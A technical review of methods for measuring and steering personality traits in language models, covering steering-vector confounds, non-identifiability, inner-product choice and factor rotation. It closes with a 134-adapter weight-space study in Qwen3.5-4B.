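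In their January preprint, Ma and colleagues did not test every method with the same changes. For the questionnaires, they reworded items or added one line about staying in character. For PVNI and the open-ended method, they used entirely new questions or reworded the instructions to show or avoid the trait. New questions are arguably a harder test than reworded ones, so this difference doesn't obviously favour PVNI, but only the open-ended method was tested with the same kinds of changes as PVNI.

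PVNI also has some stability built in, because its score always falls between its lower and upper anchors. For agreeableness in Qwen, the lower anchor was 80.5, even though the prompt discouraged agreeableness, and the upper anchor was 98.5, so no change in the activations could move the score by more than 18 points.

The strongest evidence for the method comes from a test with Chinese and English prompts in Qwen. The lower anchor for extraversion was 20.5 in Chinese and 15.0 in English, but the final scores were 42.5 and 42.9. The neutral position had shifted along the line by about enough to offset the difference in anchors, as expected if activations and judged behaviour change together. The method could have failed this test, though the test covers only one model and two languages.

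None of this shows that the scores are correct. A method that gave every model a score of 50 would have a standard deviation of zero. For neuroticism in Llama-3-8B, PVNI gave 32 and the open-ended method gave 12, both with small standard deviations. If both methods measure the same thing, at least one of them was consistently wrong.

As evidence of validity, Ma and colleagues report that PVNI's trait profile correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 with the open-ended method and at 0.88 to 0.92 with the average of the questionnaires. Each correlation uses only five points, one per trait, so it must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. All the methods also tend to rate chat models high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, which is enough to produce a high correlation. A better test would compare many models on a single trait, or check whether the scores predict behaviour in situations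 the prompts didn't cover.

The projection can also hide how far a neutral activation lies from the line through the two anchors. With h₋ = (0, 0) and h₊ = (2, 0), neutral activations of (1, 0) and (1, 10) both give c = 0.5, although the second is 10 units off the line. According to the preprint, the neutral condition may lie off the line, and a narrow set of prompts can give a stable but incomplete picture of a trait. The published version describes PVNI as a measure of behaviour under a fixed task and scoring method, not as evidence that language models have human-like personality.

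### What else differs between the two sides

In the two-dimensional example, the difference in means isolated kindness only because kind and unkind answers had the same average length. If the kind answers have ℓ = 4 and −2 and the unkind ones ℓ = 2 and −4, the difference becomes (4, 2), which is 27 degrees away from the direction for kindness alone. A larger sample with the same imbalance would not correct this error.

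The simplest remedy is to match the texts beforehand. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) built 200 sentence pairs for each Big Five trait and matched the sentences within each pair for length, topic and grammatical structure. Moskvoretskii and colleagues stopped every continuation at 64 tokens, which probably removed most differences in length as a side effect.

Another remedy is to remove the unwanted direction afterwards. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) does this with vectors for three components of empathy. It regresses each vector on the other two, keeps the residual, rescales it to a matching length and tests steering again. The rescaling matters because a shorter vector would steer less regardless of its direction.

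Removing a direction can also distort a vector. In the example, length moves activations along (1, 1). Removing that direction from (4, 2) leaves (1, −1), which is the regression direction again. As a detector, it is unaffected by length, but adding it to activations shortens answers. Subtracting only the actual difference in length, two units of (1, 1), gives the correct vector, (2, 0). Matching the texts for length has the same effect and doesn't require knowing the length direction.

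Style is harder to match. One of Moskvoretskii and colleagues' descriptions of the evil Alex is menacing, with a chessboard and "quiet malice", while its harmless counterpart is much plainer. A vector built from such pairs could partly track melodrama rather than evil. The researchers controlled style more carefully in the other formats. They asked for stories in plain everyday language and edited the dialogues so both sides had the same informal style.

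*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests for style directly by comparing persona directions with directions from prompts that vary only style or only topic. The persona prompts share one sentence frame and differ only in a short description of the writer, with the two versions matched for length. An earlier version used the same formal and casual pair in every subject area, which made the style directions look more alike across areas than they were. The final version used 12 pairs for each kind of contrast. A control for style therefore needs as much variety as the trait prompts it checks.

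If the answers on one side of the contrast use the first person more ("I enjoy watching them suffer"), the vector partly tracks self-description, which is a confound. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ruled out the first person in their instructions for the evil stories. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) examines whose trait the vector tracks by extracting one vector from a model told to have a trait and another from a model responding to a user who has it. If the two vectors were the same, they would track the presence of the trait in the conversation rather than the model's own character.

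Refusals mainly affect the directions extracted for harmful traits in chat models. If many of the harmless answers are refusals and none of the evil ones are, the difference in means includes a direction for refusing, and subtracting the vector may make the model refuse more without making it kinder. Researchers can discard refusals from both sides, ask questions that a harmless character would also answer, or compare the trait vector with one built from refusals of unrelated requests. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a judge that labelled refusals separately from trait scores.

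Shuffling the labels, a common control, doesn't detect any of these confounds. Moskvoretskii and colleagues randomly swapped the positive and negative labels of their answers and rebuilt the vectors. The real vectors changed the trait scores 3 to 10 times as much as the shuffled ones or random directions of the same length. This rules out the possibility that any vector of that length would have the same effect. But shuffling separates the labels from style, answer length and refusal as well as from the trait, so a vector that tracked only melodrama could pass the test.

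Testing a vector in a different format from the one that produced it is a stricter test. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' narration vector raised evil in dialogue by 25.5 points, although the two formats share little in style. The vector therefore tracks something that isn't specific to stories, though it could still be something the evil examples in both formats share, such as a generally negative tone.

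## Can different directions have the same effect on a model?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues' three evil vectors had similar effects although the cosines between them were below 0.5. The vectors might share a part that affects the model's later layers and differ only in parts that don't. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that for any steering vector, infinitely many vectors in other directions have the same effect, so behavioural tests can't single out one of them as the model's direction for a trait. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the observations can't determine it. A workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, accepted the paper.

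### The null-space argument

Steering adds αv to the activation h at one layer. The later layers turn the result into logits, the raw scores for every possible next token. For a small push, the logits o change roughly in proportion to the push:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary and one column per coordinate of h. Each entry is the rate at which one logit changes as one coordinate changes. The null space of J contains every vector n for which Jn = 0. Adding such a vector to v does not change the approximation, because J(v + n) = Jv.

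Suppose a model has three coordinates and its output depends only on the first two. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) then have identical effects, although their cosine similarity is only about 0.20. So do (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5), which point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.92.

Venkatesh and Kurapath state in their Proposition 1 that every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents that aren't multiples of it. They call two vectors equivalent only if they produce identical outputs for every prompt and every steering strength. They assume that the later layers are smooth enough to have a Jacobian, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and that steering can change the output.

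Venkatesh and Kurapath give a second argument. If someone multiplies all the activations by an invertible matrix A and adjusts the next layer's weights to compensate, the model computes the same function, but steering with Av now has the effect that steering with v had before. This compares two models with different weights, so, as they acknowledge, nobody can use this transformation in a model whose weights are fixed.

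### Does the proof hold across prompts and strengths?

The three assumptions don't guarantee a null space. With typical sizes of 50,000 tokens and 4,000 coordinates, a Jacobian can respond at least slightly to every direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that its effective rank (the number of directions it responds to appreciably) is much lower. They count responses below a cut-off, such as a ten-thousandth of the largest, as zero. But a long enough vector in a direction with a weak effect would still change the output, so their argument supports at most approximate equivalence between vectors of limited length.

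The Jacobian also differs from prompt to prompt. Because equivalence is defined over all prompts, the extra vector n must lie in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. A vector can lie in the null space for one prompt but not for another. Suppose the three-coordinate model rescales each activation to length 1 before reading the first two coordinates, much as the normalisation steps in a transformer do. A tiny push along the third coordinate then has almost no effect on a prompt with activation (0, 3, 0). If the activation is (0, 3, 4), the same push lengthens the vector, so the rescaling shrinks the second coordinate and the output changes.

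Venkatesh and Kurapath recognise that the null spaces of different prompts' Jacobians need to overlap, and assert that they do because the model's weights fix them. They put the effective rank at 57 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. If different prompts' Jacobians responded to unrelated sets of directions, 72 prompts would leave no shared null space in Llama, and 15 would leave none in Qwen. If they all responded to the same directions, adding prompts would never shrink the shared null space. Real models probably fall in between, but the paper doesn't compare the Jacobians of different prompts.

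The rank estimates come from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts. This measures how the activations vary, but doesn't show which directions the later layers respond to. The activations of 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so this method would find a low rank in any large model. The figures are also inconsistent. The two ranks imply null spaces covering 99 and 93 per cent of the dimensions, but the paper gives a range of 86 to 94 per cent, and an earlier version gave 20 to 25 per cent.

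Stronger steering creates a further problem, because the linear approximation holds only for small pushes. In the model that rescales its activations, starting from (0, 3, 0), the two vectors have these effects:

| Steering strength | Output with (1, 0, 0) | Output with (1, 0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.03, 1.00) | (0.03, 0.99) |
| 1 | (0.32, 0.95) | (0.17, 0.51) |

The vectors have nearly the same effect at the lower strength but clearly different effects at the higher one. The approximation may well fail when steering is strong enough to change a model's character.

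### The experiments with perpendicular vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the behavioural consequences of their claim in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For formality, politeness and humour, they built a difference-in-means vector v from 50 pairs of prompts. They drew random vectors perpendicular to v and steered the models with v, with v plus a perpendicular vector, and with the perpendicular vector alone. They generated ten answers to each of 100 new prompts and scored each answer from 0 to 1, mainly by looking for marker words such as polite or rude expressions.

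They expected v and the altered vector to give nearly equal average scores, with a Cohen's d (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) below 0.2, and they expected the two sets of scores to be highly correlated. With ten random vectors per trait, they found:

| Model | Trait | Cohen's d | Correlation | Perpendicular vector alone, relative to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Formality | 0.08 | 0.29 | 100.4% |
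| Qwen | Politeness | 0.09 | 0.41 | 100.6% |
| Qwen | Humour | 0.07 | 0.04 | 100.5% |
| Llama | Formality | 0.10 | 0.19 | 96.8% |
| Llama | Politeness | 0.09 | 0.35 | 100.4% |
| Llama | Humour | 0.12 | 0.02 | 95.9% |

The averages were as close as predicted, but the correlations were low. The last column is a bigger problem for the theory, because a vector in the null space should do nothing by itself, yet these random vectors appeared to work about as well as v. In a linear model, effects add up, so if adding n to v changes nothing, n has no effect. If n alone also has the same effect as v, then v has no effect either.

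The most likely explanation is that none of the vectors moved the scores much, and that the percentages compare the scores themselves rather than their changes from the unsteered level. In a further test of formality at strengths from 0 to 2, the paper describes differences of up to 0.022 as less than 2.5 per cent, which implies scores of about 0.9 out of 1 and leaves little room for any vector to raise them. By contrast, random directions had far less effect than trait vectors in Moskvoretskii and colleagues' experiments, which tested a different model and used a language model as the judge.

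Measurements of the logits also count against the null-space explanation. In the latest version of the paper, perpendicular vectors moved the logits 54 to 105 per cent as far as the trait vectors did, so the later layers responded to them. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that these changes are incoherent and average out. They may be right, but the vectors would then give equal trait scores without giving identical outputs.

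### What stays undetermined in a difference in means?

A difference in means is still well defined once a researcher has fixed the population of texts, the layer and the token positions. Venkatesh and Kurapath use a standard statistical bound to show that more data can't resolve the ambiguity, but their calculation applies to someone who infers the direction v from the logits. A researcher who averages activations measures every coordinate, including any that later layers ignore.

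If the difference in means is (1, 0, 5), the two sets of texts differ by 5 on the third coordinate, but that coordinate might reflect only the topic of the texts. A steering test can't show which part of the vector produces the effect. This matters if the researcher also uses the vector for monitoring, because two vectors that steer identically can give different results about whether the trait is present. For example, an activation of (0, 0, 4) has a projection of 0 on (1, 0, 0) and 3.9 on (1, 0, 5).

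To recover a single direction from behaviour, researchers need further assumptions. One version of the paper proposes four:

- **Independence.** The underlying traits vary independently and don't all follow bell curves. The condition on bell curves matters because, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain, linear models with Gaussian variables are often unidentifiable.
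- **Sparsity.** Each difference between texts involves only a few underlying factors. *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (2025) derives identifiability guarantees from this assumption for pairs of texts that differ in several concepts at once, and tests the method on Llama-3.1.
- **Several environments.** The trait has the same effect under different kinds of prompt, while accidental correlations change. Even under ideal conditions, this recovers the traits only up to an invertible transformation, which could mix several of them together.
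- **Consistency across layers.** A direction at one layer must map onto the direction at the next. This rules out some candidates but needn't leave only one.

Venkatesh and Kurapath left a full test of these conditions to future work. Each condition helps only if it is true of the traits being studied. Kindness and warmth probably rise and fall together, for example, so a method that assumes they are independent could give the wrong direction for both.

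### Cosines depend on the choice of inner product

Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on the inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. Researchers normally use the dot product, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that training gives no reason to prefer it at a model's output.

A language model assigns word y after context x a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final vector for the context and γ(y) is the output vector for the word. If we replace every γ with Aγ + β and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A and constant vector β, all the probabilities stay the same, but the angles between word vectors generally change. Since the training objective depends only on the probabilities, it has the same value for both versions.

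Park and colleagues propose a causal inner product, which makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary freely of each other. Gender and the choice between English and French are such a pair, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. The choices between English and French and between English and Russian are not. Park and colleagues assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one freely varying concept reveals almost nothing about the other. This leads to the formula

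⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ w

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors.

For example, suppose every word vector has the form a(1, 0) + b(1, 1), where a represents gender, b represents language, and the two are independent with variance 1. The ordinary cosine between the concept directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.71. The covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The causal inner product of the two directions is therefore 0.

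Multiplying a direction among word vectors by the same matrix, the inverse covariance, gives a direction for steering. For the gender direction (1, 0), the result is (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to the context vector changes the relative probability of male and female words but not of English and French ones, because its dot product is 1 with the gender direction and 0 with the language direction (1, 1). Park and colleagues prove this relationship in general under their assumptions and test it in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

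The remedy doesn't determine a unique inner product. In d dimensions, requiring freely varying concepts to be perpendicular leaves d free parameters, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them. Their formula uses the simplest choice.

The method is also hard to apply to personality traits. Its formula concerns word vectors at the output, whereas researchers usually extract trait directions from middle layers. Kindness has no obvious equivalent of swapping "king" for "queen". And because the method assumes which concepts can vary independently, citing the resulting right angles as evidence that two traits are independent would be circular.

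Later work has extended the idea. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) applied the framework to more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the causal inner product to place contexts and words in one shared space. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats causal inner products near zero as a sign that concepts are approximately separable, and structured departures from zero as a sign that they remain associated.

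But a value near zero may be weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the right angles predicted by Park and colleagues' framework appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Yao and colleagues cite an argument by Golechha and colleagues that adjusting for covariance can itself produce near-right angles, in addition to those expected by chance in high dimensions. A better test would check whether concepts that can't vary independently, such as English versus French and English versus Russian, have values clearly different from zero.

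Some results don't depend on the choice of inner product. Yao and colleagues point out that computing a difference in means requires only averaging and subtraction, whereas PCA and cosines need a chosen geometry. Two vectors in exactly the same direction have a cosine of 1 under every inner product, but whether two traits are perpendicular depends on which one is used. The problem is worse for directions taken from the query and key vectors inside attention heads. There, a change to the queries can cancel a change to the keys, so the angles between directions can vary while the function stays the same. That change doesn't affect the residual stream.

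### What a successful steering test shows

Different directions can have the same effect on a trait score even if the model has no null space. A small push v changes a score by g·v on average, where g contains the score's average rate of change along each coordinate. All vectors with the same dot product with g therefore have the same average effect. In a 4,096-dimensional model, fixing the effect on one score still lets v vary in 4,095 dimensions, and fixing the effects on 100 behavioural measures leaves at least 3,996. If a judge added the two outputs of the original three-coordinate model, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) would have the same effect on the score, although they are perpendicular and change different outputs.

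This could explain why Braun and colleagues found that all seven of their prompt types produced vectors that steered in the intended direction on average, with none clearly best. It could also explain why the vectors Moskvoretskii and colleagues took from early in training still steered the finished model.

A successful steering test shows that adding a direction v to a model's activations shifts the measured behaviour for the prompts and strengths tested. Other directions may have the same effect, parts of v may contribute nothing, and the model may not use v when it displays the trait without steering.

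Researchers can test which parts of a vector produce its effect by steering with each part separately. If (1, 0, 0) reproduces the full effect of (1, 0, 5) and (0, 0, 5) does nothing at the same strength, the third coordinate isn't needed for steering. Comparing the logits as well as the trait scores would show whether two vectors change the model's output in the same way or only produce the same trait scores.

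## Are the main axes fixed, or do they depend on rotation and on how many are kept?

Researchers who extract vectors for many traits or characters often summarise them with a few axes. Lu and colleagues, for example, plotted their role vectors along the top three principal components. Such axes can change even when every vector replicates exactly, because researchers also choose how to orient the axes, whether to subtract the average vector first, and how many axes to keep.

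### Different axes, same correlations

Factor analysis models a list of trait scores x as

x = Lf + e

L is the table of loadings, with one row per trait and one column per factor. The vector f contains the factor values, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and e contains the part specific to each trait. Under this model, the correlation between two traits is the sum of the products of their loadings.

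An orthogonal matrix R turns or reflects the axes without changing any length or angle. Multiplying it by its transpose Rᵀ gives the identity matrix, so

(LR)(Rᵀf) = L(RRᵀ)f = Lf

The new loadings LR and the new factors Rᵀf therefore reproduce the data exactly as well as the old ones.

Suppose "kind" has loadings (0.6, 0.6) and "diligent" has loadings (0.6, −0.6), with the opposite signs for "unkind" and "lazy". The last two columns show the loadings after a turn of 45 degrees:

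| Trait | General goodness | Contrast | Diligence | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Diligent | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Unkind | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.85 |
| Lazy | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.85 | 0 |

Before the rotation, a researcher would report one dimension of general goodness and another that contrasts kind but lazy characters with unkind but diligent ones. After it, the researcher would report dimensions of diligence and kindness. Both solutions imply the same correlations between traits, including 0 between "kind" and "diligent" and −0.72 between "kind" and "unkind".

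PCA chooses axes by variance, starting with the axis that has the most. The variance along an axis is its eigenvalue. In this example the top two eigenvalues are both 1.72, so all axes in the plane of the first two have the same variance, and PCA doesn't determine a unique perpendicular pair.

Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties cause much the same problem. Suppose "kind" and "unkind" correlate at −0.75, "diligent" and "lazy" correlate at −0.70, and the two pairs are unrelated. The first axis is kindness, with an eigenvalue of 1.75 against 1.70 for diligence. If "kind" and "diligent" instead correlate at 0.05, with matching changes for their opposites, the first axis turns by 38 degrees, most of the way to a general goodness axis that weights both pairs equally. With 400 observations, sampling error often produces a correlation that large. If the two pairs had correlated at −0.90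 and −0.40, the same change would have turned the axis by only 11 degrees.

If the next eigenvalue is well below those of the two axes, the plane containing them can be stable even when the axes rotate within it. In that case, comparing the planes from two samples is more informative than comparing each sample's first component.

### How varimax and oblimin choose axes

Varimax, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser proposed in 1958, favors columns with a few large loadings and many near zero. It squares the loadings, computes the variance of the squares within each column, and selects the rotation with the largest total variance. In the example, every squared loading is 0.36 before the rotation, so the total is 0. After the rotation, each column has two squared loadings of 0.72 and two of 0, which raises the total to 0.26, so varimax selects the kindness and diligence axes.

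Another standard criterion, quartimax, maximises the sum of the fourth powers of the loadings, and it can select different axes from varimax. Suppose we add six words for overall goodness and badness, such as "admirable" and "awful", with loadings of (±0.85, 0) on the original axes. The general goodness axis now scores higher on quartimax, by 4.15 to 3.63, while the kindness and diligence axes still score higher on varimax, by 0.10 to 0.06. Varimax tends to split a factor on which most words load, so if it doesn't return a general factor, that is weak evidence that the data contain none.

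Both criteria keep the axes perpendicular, so the factors stay uncorrelated, but kind characters may also tend to be diligent. Oblimin allows the factors to correlate. Its most common form minimises the products of each trait's squared loadings on different factors, so that each trait loads mainly on one. If the kindness and diligence factors correlate at 0.4, perpendicular axes give "kind" loadings of about 0.83 and 0.17. Oblimin can give it loadings of 0.85 and 0 and report the correlation between the factors separately.

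### When can data identify a rotation?

Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that if the factors follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), every rotation fits the data equally well. Many statisticians concluded that rotated factors can't estimate anything real. In *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020), Rohe and Zeng argue that this conclusion doesn't extend to factors with other distributions.

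This argument rests on a theorem by James Clerk Maxwell. Among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian looks the same after every rotation. If independent factors have any other distribution, the data therefore contain information about their original axes. Varimax can find those axes only if the factors have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. A Gaussian variable has a kurtosis of exactly 3, and higher values usually mean that most cases are near the average and a few are extreme.

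Suppose kindness and diligence are independent, and each is 0 for 90 per cent of characters and +1 or −1 for the rest. Each then has a kurtosis of 10. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees mixes the two traits and lowers the kurtosis of each axis to 6.5, so varimax can identify the original axes. If both traits were Gaussian, the kurtosis would be 3 at every angle.

The method can also produce the wrong axes. If every character is either +1 or −1 on each trait, with equal chances, the kurtosis is 1 on the true axes and 2 after the rotation. Varimax applied to the characters' scores would therefore produce the general goodness and contrast axes. Prompting a model to be either very kind or very unkind, with nothing in between, could create such data.

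Rohe and Zeng also prove that any variable equal to zero more than five-sixths of the time has a kurtosis above 3. This supports Louis Thurstone's practice, in the 1930s and 1940s, of looking for rotations in which most loadings are near zero. He checked a rotation by plotting pairs of factors and looking for points concentrated in streaks along the axes. He wrote that points spread evenly inside a circle leave "one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". Rohe and Zeng found such streaks in data on which words appeared in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, and varimax aligned the streaks with the axes.

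Sets of trait vectors are much smaller. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, show that the number of observations needed to recover k factors grows at least as fast as k², and that their guarantee requires more as the kurtosis approaches 3. For nine factors k² is 81, but the theorem leaves constants unspecified, so a researcher can't use it to determine whether 100 or 200 traits are enough. The guarantee also assumes independent factors, which is doubtful for personality traits. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) makes the same assumption and acknowledges a long-standing controversy over what varimax means.

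### Reversing a scale can change the axes

A scale from lazy to diligent contains the same information as one from diligent to lazy, and in a questionnaire the choice makes no difference to PCA. The researcher subtracts each item's average over people, so reversing an item only flips the signs of its centred scores and its loadings.

For trait vectors, the average is over traits. Suppose the kindness vector (kind minus unkind) is (3, 1) and the diligence vector is (3, −1). If the researcher reverses the diligence scale and calls it laziness, its vector becomes (−3, 1).

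| | Kindness and diligence | Kindness and laziness |
|---|---|---|
| Average vector | (3, 0) | (0, 1) |
| First axis after subtracting the average | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| First axis without subtracting it | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Reversing one scale turns the first centred axis by 90 degrees. The uncentred axis does not change, because uncentred PCA uses only the sum of the products vvᵀ, and (−v)(−v)ᵀ = vvᵀ.

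Without centring, however, an unwanted component shared by every vector, such as the effect of asking the model to act in character at all, may become the first axis. Rohe and Zeng also show that without centring, the perpendicular rotation used by varimax generally can't recover factors whose averages differ from zero.

Including each scale in both directions solves the problem when each vector is the difference between two poles, because v and −v cancel and the average is zero. It works less well when the researcher measures "kind" and "unkind" separately against a neutral baseline, because the two vectors needn't be exact opposites and the average depends on how many words the list contains for each pole.

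### How many axes should a researcher keep?

Keeping too few axes merges distinct traits, while keeping too many splits traits or leads researchers to label noise as a trait. An old rule is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, the variance of a single standardised trait. Random data also produce eigenvalues above 1, so psychologists often use parallel analysis instead.

Parallel analysis generates many sets of random data with unrelated variables, each with the same number of variables and observations as the real set. It keeps the real components whose eigenvalues exceed, say, the 95th percentile of the corresponding random ones. In the version that the statistician Dobriban describes, the random data come from shuffling the values within each variable separately, which destroys the relations between variables.

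The eigenvalue an axis must exceed to stand out from chance depends on the number of observations. If N people had random, unrelated scores on p traits, the largest eigenvalue would be about (1 + √(p/N))². For 134 traits, this is 3.8 with 150 people and 1.2 with 20,000. It falls with more observations because large chance correlations become rarer.

In a questionnaire study, N is the number of people. When a researcher computes cosines between trait vectors, N is the number of coordinates, since each coordinate supplies one value for every trait. But coordinates aren't independent draws from a population. Writing each coordinate twice would double N without changing any cosine, and parallel analysis might then keep more factors. Rotating the activation space also preserves the cosines but changes the values in each coordinate, so a parallel analysis that shuffles those values can keep a different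 number of factors, even though the two descriptions of the model are equivalent.

Weight updates, the changes training makes to a model's parameters, have the same problem on a larger scale. They contain millions of numbers, but the training method may allow them to vary in far fewer independent ways.

### A study of 134 traits in Qwen3.5-4B

One project applied these methods to 134 traits in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. Its main write-up, the persona-curvature wiki's *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), is an unreviewed blog post draft dated 8 September 2026, with gaps where experiments were still running. No published version appears to exist as of early October 2026. Anthropic's model Claude compiled the rest of the persona-curvature wiki (2026) from the project's files, and the wiki lists many corrections to earlier claims.

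The main analysis concerns weight updates, so its factors aren't trait directions in activation space. For each trait, the project trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original model, which stays unchanged. The traits were 100 adjectives that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had published as markers of the Big Five, 20 for each factor, and 34 adjectives from a broader list. Another language model wrote a description of each trait in 120 to 200 words, then wrote pairs of answers to prompts, one from a character with the trait and one from a character with the opposite trait. The project trained Qwen to prefer the first answer in each pair, using the same 445 prompts for every trait. The adapter method and much of the training recipe followed earlier work, including *Persona Cartography* (2026), which trained adapters for the Big Five in six models.

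The persona-curvature wiki's *Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo* treats each adapter's weight update as a single vector and computes the cosine between every pair. The first five principal components account for 12.5, 11.0, 5.0, 3.6 and 2.6 per cent of the variance. The first two shares are similar and each is more than twice the third, so the plane those two components span is probably more stable than either axis within it.

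The researchers also ran a factor analysis with oblimin rotation. Five factors accounted for 32 per cent of the average trait's variance and nine for 36 per cent, so about two-thirds of a typical weight update was specific to its trait. Correlations among the five factors were small, at most 0.28 in absolute value.

How many factors parallel analysis kept depended on the assumed sample size, as the persona-curvature wiki's *Factor analysis of the adapter Gram* reports:

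| Assumed sample size | Factors kept |
|---|---|
| 150 | 5 |
| 300 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 8 |
| 1,528 | 9 |
| 5,809 | 12 |
| 20,000 | 14 |

The project used an earlier experiment's estimate of the effective number of dimensions, 1,528, which gave nine factors. According to the wiki, "There is no true N", and the researchers chose to extract five factors so they could compare them with the Big Five.

### How closely do the factors match the Big Five?

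For each Big Five factor, the researchers made a target column with +1 for words at its positive pole, −1 for words at its negative pole and 0 for all others. They then computed the congruence coefficient between each target and each of the five factors:

| Factor found in the weight updates | Closest Big Five factor | Congruence |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Agreeableness | 0.66 |
| Competence | Conscientiousness | 0.57 |
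| Fearful withdrawal | Emotional stability | 0.41 |
| Arousal | Extraversion | 0.54 |
| Imagination | Intellect | 0.68 |

None of the five factors reaches 0.85, the usual minimum for a fair match. But each is closest to a different target, which would be unlikely if the trait words had no relation to the weights.

Part of the shortfall comes from how the factors are rotated. On *Explore the chart*, the companion site to Personality in weight space, fearful withdrawal also matches extraversion with a congruence of 0.34, and arousal also matches emotional stability at −0.35. The site therefore treats these two factors as a rotation of extraversion and emotional stability. If their columns of loadings are roughly perpendicular, turning them by about 35 degrees would raise the congruence to about 0.64 for extraversion and 0.53 for emotional stability. These values are still low, and choosing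 a rotation to fit a target usually improves the match even when the data are noise.

Keeping nine factors instead of five changes the matches again. The best match for extraversion falls from 0.54 to 0.41, while the best match for emotional stability rises from 0.41 to 0.49. Two factors are now closest to agreeableness, one with "warm" and "kind" among its leading words and another with "envious", "selfish" and "jealous". A claim that Qwen's weight updates contain a single factor for warmth therefore depends on keeping only five factors.

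Rotation also decides whether a general factor of goodness appears. The researchers compared each factor with a target that assigned +1 to every word at a positive pole and −1 to every word at a negative pole. A factor that perfectly matched any one of the Big Five would score 0.45 on this target. The best score among the five factors was 0.59 before rotation, 0.27 after varimax and 0.32 after oblimin. The correlations were identical in all three cases, so counting rotated factors can't settle whether the traits share an evaluative dimension.

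The published congruences were also computed after subtracting the average weight update (centring). Without that step, the best match falls for all five targets, for example from 0.54 to 0.33 for extraversion and from 0.66 to 0.54 for agreeableness. The average depends on how many words in the list come from each pole, so a different list could change these figures. For emotional stability, the persona-curvature wiki's *Source contradictions* records 6 words at one pole and 14 at the other.

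Goldberg's list may also make it easier to recover five axes by rotation. If each word loaded on only one factor, 80 of the 100 loadings in each column would be zero, and with equal numbers of words at the two poles the kurtosis would be 5. The sparse pattern that varimax and oblimin favor therefore comes partly from how psychologists selected the words.

### What the control adapters show

The project trained two more sets of 100 adapters as controls. In one, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in half of each trait's pairs, so the pairs no longer consistently favored the trait. The persona-curvature wiki's *Factor analysis of the null arms* reports that parallel analysis kept no factors for this control set at the project's usual sample size. The factors in the main analysis therefore don't result merely from using the same base model, prompts and training procedure.

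This control can also be used to choose the number of axes without assuming a sample size, by comparing the real eigenvalues with those of the swapped adapters. Eleven principal components had eigenvalues above those of the swapped adapters, according to Personality in weight space's *The exact Gram, the factor analysis, and the controls*. That is more than either number of factors used in the factor analysis, though PCA and factor analysis needn't give the same count.

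The cosines between the swapped adapters had a standard deviation of 0.0071. Random vectors with about 20,000 independent coordinates would have this spread, and that is far more than the 1,528 the project assumed. But at 20,000, parallel analysis kept ten factors even for the swapped adapters, so 20,000 is too high. Together, these results suggest that no single sample size describes these weight updates well.

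For the other control, the researchers gave each trait name the complete training data of a different trait. Parallel analysis kept eight factors, but their best congruence with the Big Five was only 0.24. When the researchers relabelled each adapter with the trait its training data came from, the original five factors returned with congruences of 0.98 to 1.00. The training data, not the trait name, therefore determine an adapter's position.

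As the wiki points out, the near-perfect congruences aren't an independent replication, because these adapters used the same data and random starting weights as the originals. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that no principal component in the main analysis exceeded its counterpart in this control. The comparison tests the labels and can't show how many components are real.

### A second training run

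To test the effect of the random start, the researchers retrained the adapters for 40 of the traits on the same data from new starting weights. The cosine between the old and new weight updates for the same trait averaged only 0.018. Yet each new adapter's nearest neighbour among the 134 originals was the one for its own trait.

The low cosine follows from the training method. Each update is a product of two thin matrices, BA, where A starts at random and hardly changes during training. In each layer, A confines the update to 64 of 2,560 input dimensions. Two random sets of 64 dimensions overlap by about 64/2,560, or 0.025, so even updates trained for the same trait have a cosine near zero.

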